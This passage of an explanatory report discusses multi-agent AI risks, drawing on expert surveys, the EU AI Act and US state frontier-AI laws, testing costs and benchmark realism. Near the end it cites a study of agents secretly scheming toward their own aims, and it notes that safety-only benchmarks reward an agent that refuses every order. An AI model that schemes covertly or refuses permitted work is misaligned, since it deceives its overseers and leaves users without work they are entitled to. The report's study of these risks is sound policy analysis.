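The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not in this group, though 109 of the experts claimed expertise in them. They were also outside the top five when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most.

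The experts may have considered a risk serious even if it missed the top five. The five highest severity scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5, so a risk could miss the list by very little. Even if governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030. Saeri and colleagues caution that risk specialists may overestimate extreme outcomes.

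The categories also overlap. One expert called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a separate risk. If a group of agents carried out a cyberattack, an expert might count the harm under cyberattacks. The survey took place before the July incident, which might have changed some answers.

In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists rated possible research topics by importance and by how much progress seemed feasible, and work on multi-agent interactions consistently ranked highly. This ranking is compatible with rating the risk as moderately severe, because such a risk can still be a good research topic if people have done little work on it.

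The Delphi panel gave most of the responsibility for AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that voluntary action by developers is not enough, because everyone benefits when a developer slows down for safety, but that developer bears the loss.

### What the law counts

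The main laws on advanced AI impose duties based on the model and the company behind it, not on how many copies are running. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents.

The European Commission can also consider how many registered users a model has. This is the closest measure in the Act's test to the number of copies running, but a business user might run one session or a thousand. The Act places separate duties on the providers and users of AI systems in listed high-risk fields, such as recruitment and credit scoring, but the list does not include buying timber.

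California's 2025 frontier law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish their safety frameworks. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act also applies to large developers of frontier models and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

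A good reason to regulate the developer is that it can change or withdraw a model for every customer at once, provided it hasn't released the weights. After the July incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the activity, which stopped all of its copies.

A threshold based on a model's training reveals little about how people later use it. The duties that the threshold triggers don't automatically grow when a customer goes from ten agents to 10,000, even though the group may start to behave differently. A developer can consider scale when it assesses a model's risks, but it may not know which other agents its customers' agents will interact with.

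Counting instances would be difficult too. A customer could stay under a limit on instances by giving each agent more work or by spreading agents across several providers. A rule based on what the agents can do together, such as how much money they can spend without approval, would be harder to avoid and more directly related to the possible harm.

### Cost, usefulness and realism

Group testing could be too expensive for a small company, particularly if it has to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changes its model. Cheaper methods can cover some of the testing. ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a language model imitates an agent's tools, takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real test environment. Human reviewers judged only 68.8% of the failures it found to be real risks, so it is better suited to an initial search for failures than to a final decision. Platforms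 could also spread the cost by running one group test for all their members.

Safety measures can also make agents less useful. If the furniture maker places 500 orders a month and a manager spends ten minutes approving each one, the approvals take 83 hours. If only the 40 largest orders need approval, they take under seven hours, and a spending cap can limit the rest. Companies need to measure how much usefulness they lose, but 24 of the 40 benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed measure only safety, so an agent that refused every order could look perfect on them.

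The objection that tests are unrealistic is harder to answer. Li and colleagues report that more realistic benchmarks consistently find more unsafe behaviour than simpler ones that test similar risks. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so realism may not explain the whole gap, but finding no unsafe behaviour in a simple test still calls for caution. Small details can greatly change the results. In one study of scheming, in which agents secretly pursue their own aims, removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%.

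An unrealistic test can still reveal a fault worth fixing, but passing it is much weaker evidence that no faults remain. That is why testing continues during limited deployment under the 2025 Gradient method. The furniture maker would raise the $500 limit in steps and return to small orders when it changes its model, adds many more agents or starts dealing with a new supplier's agents.
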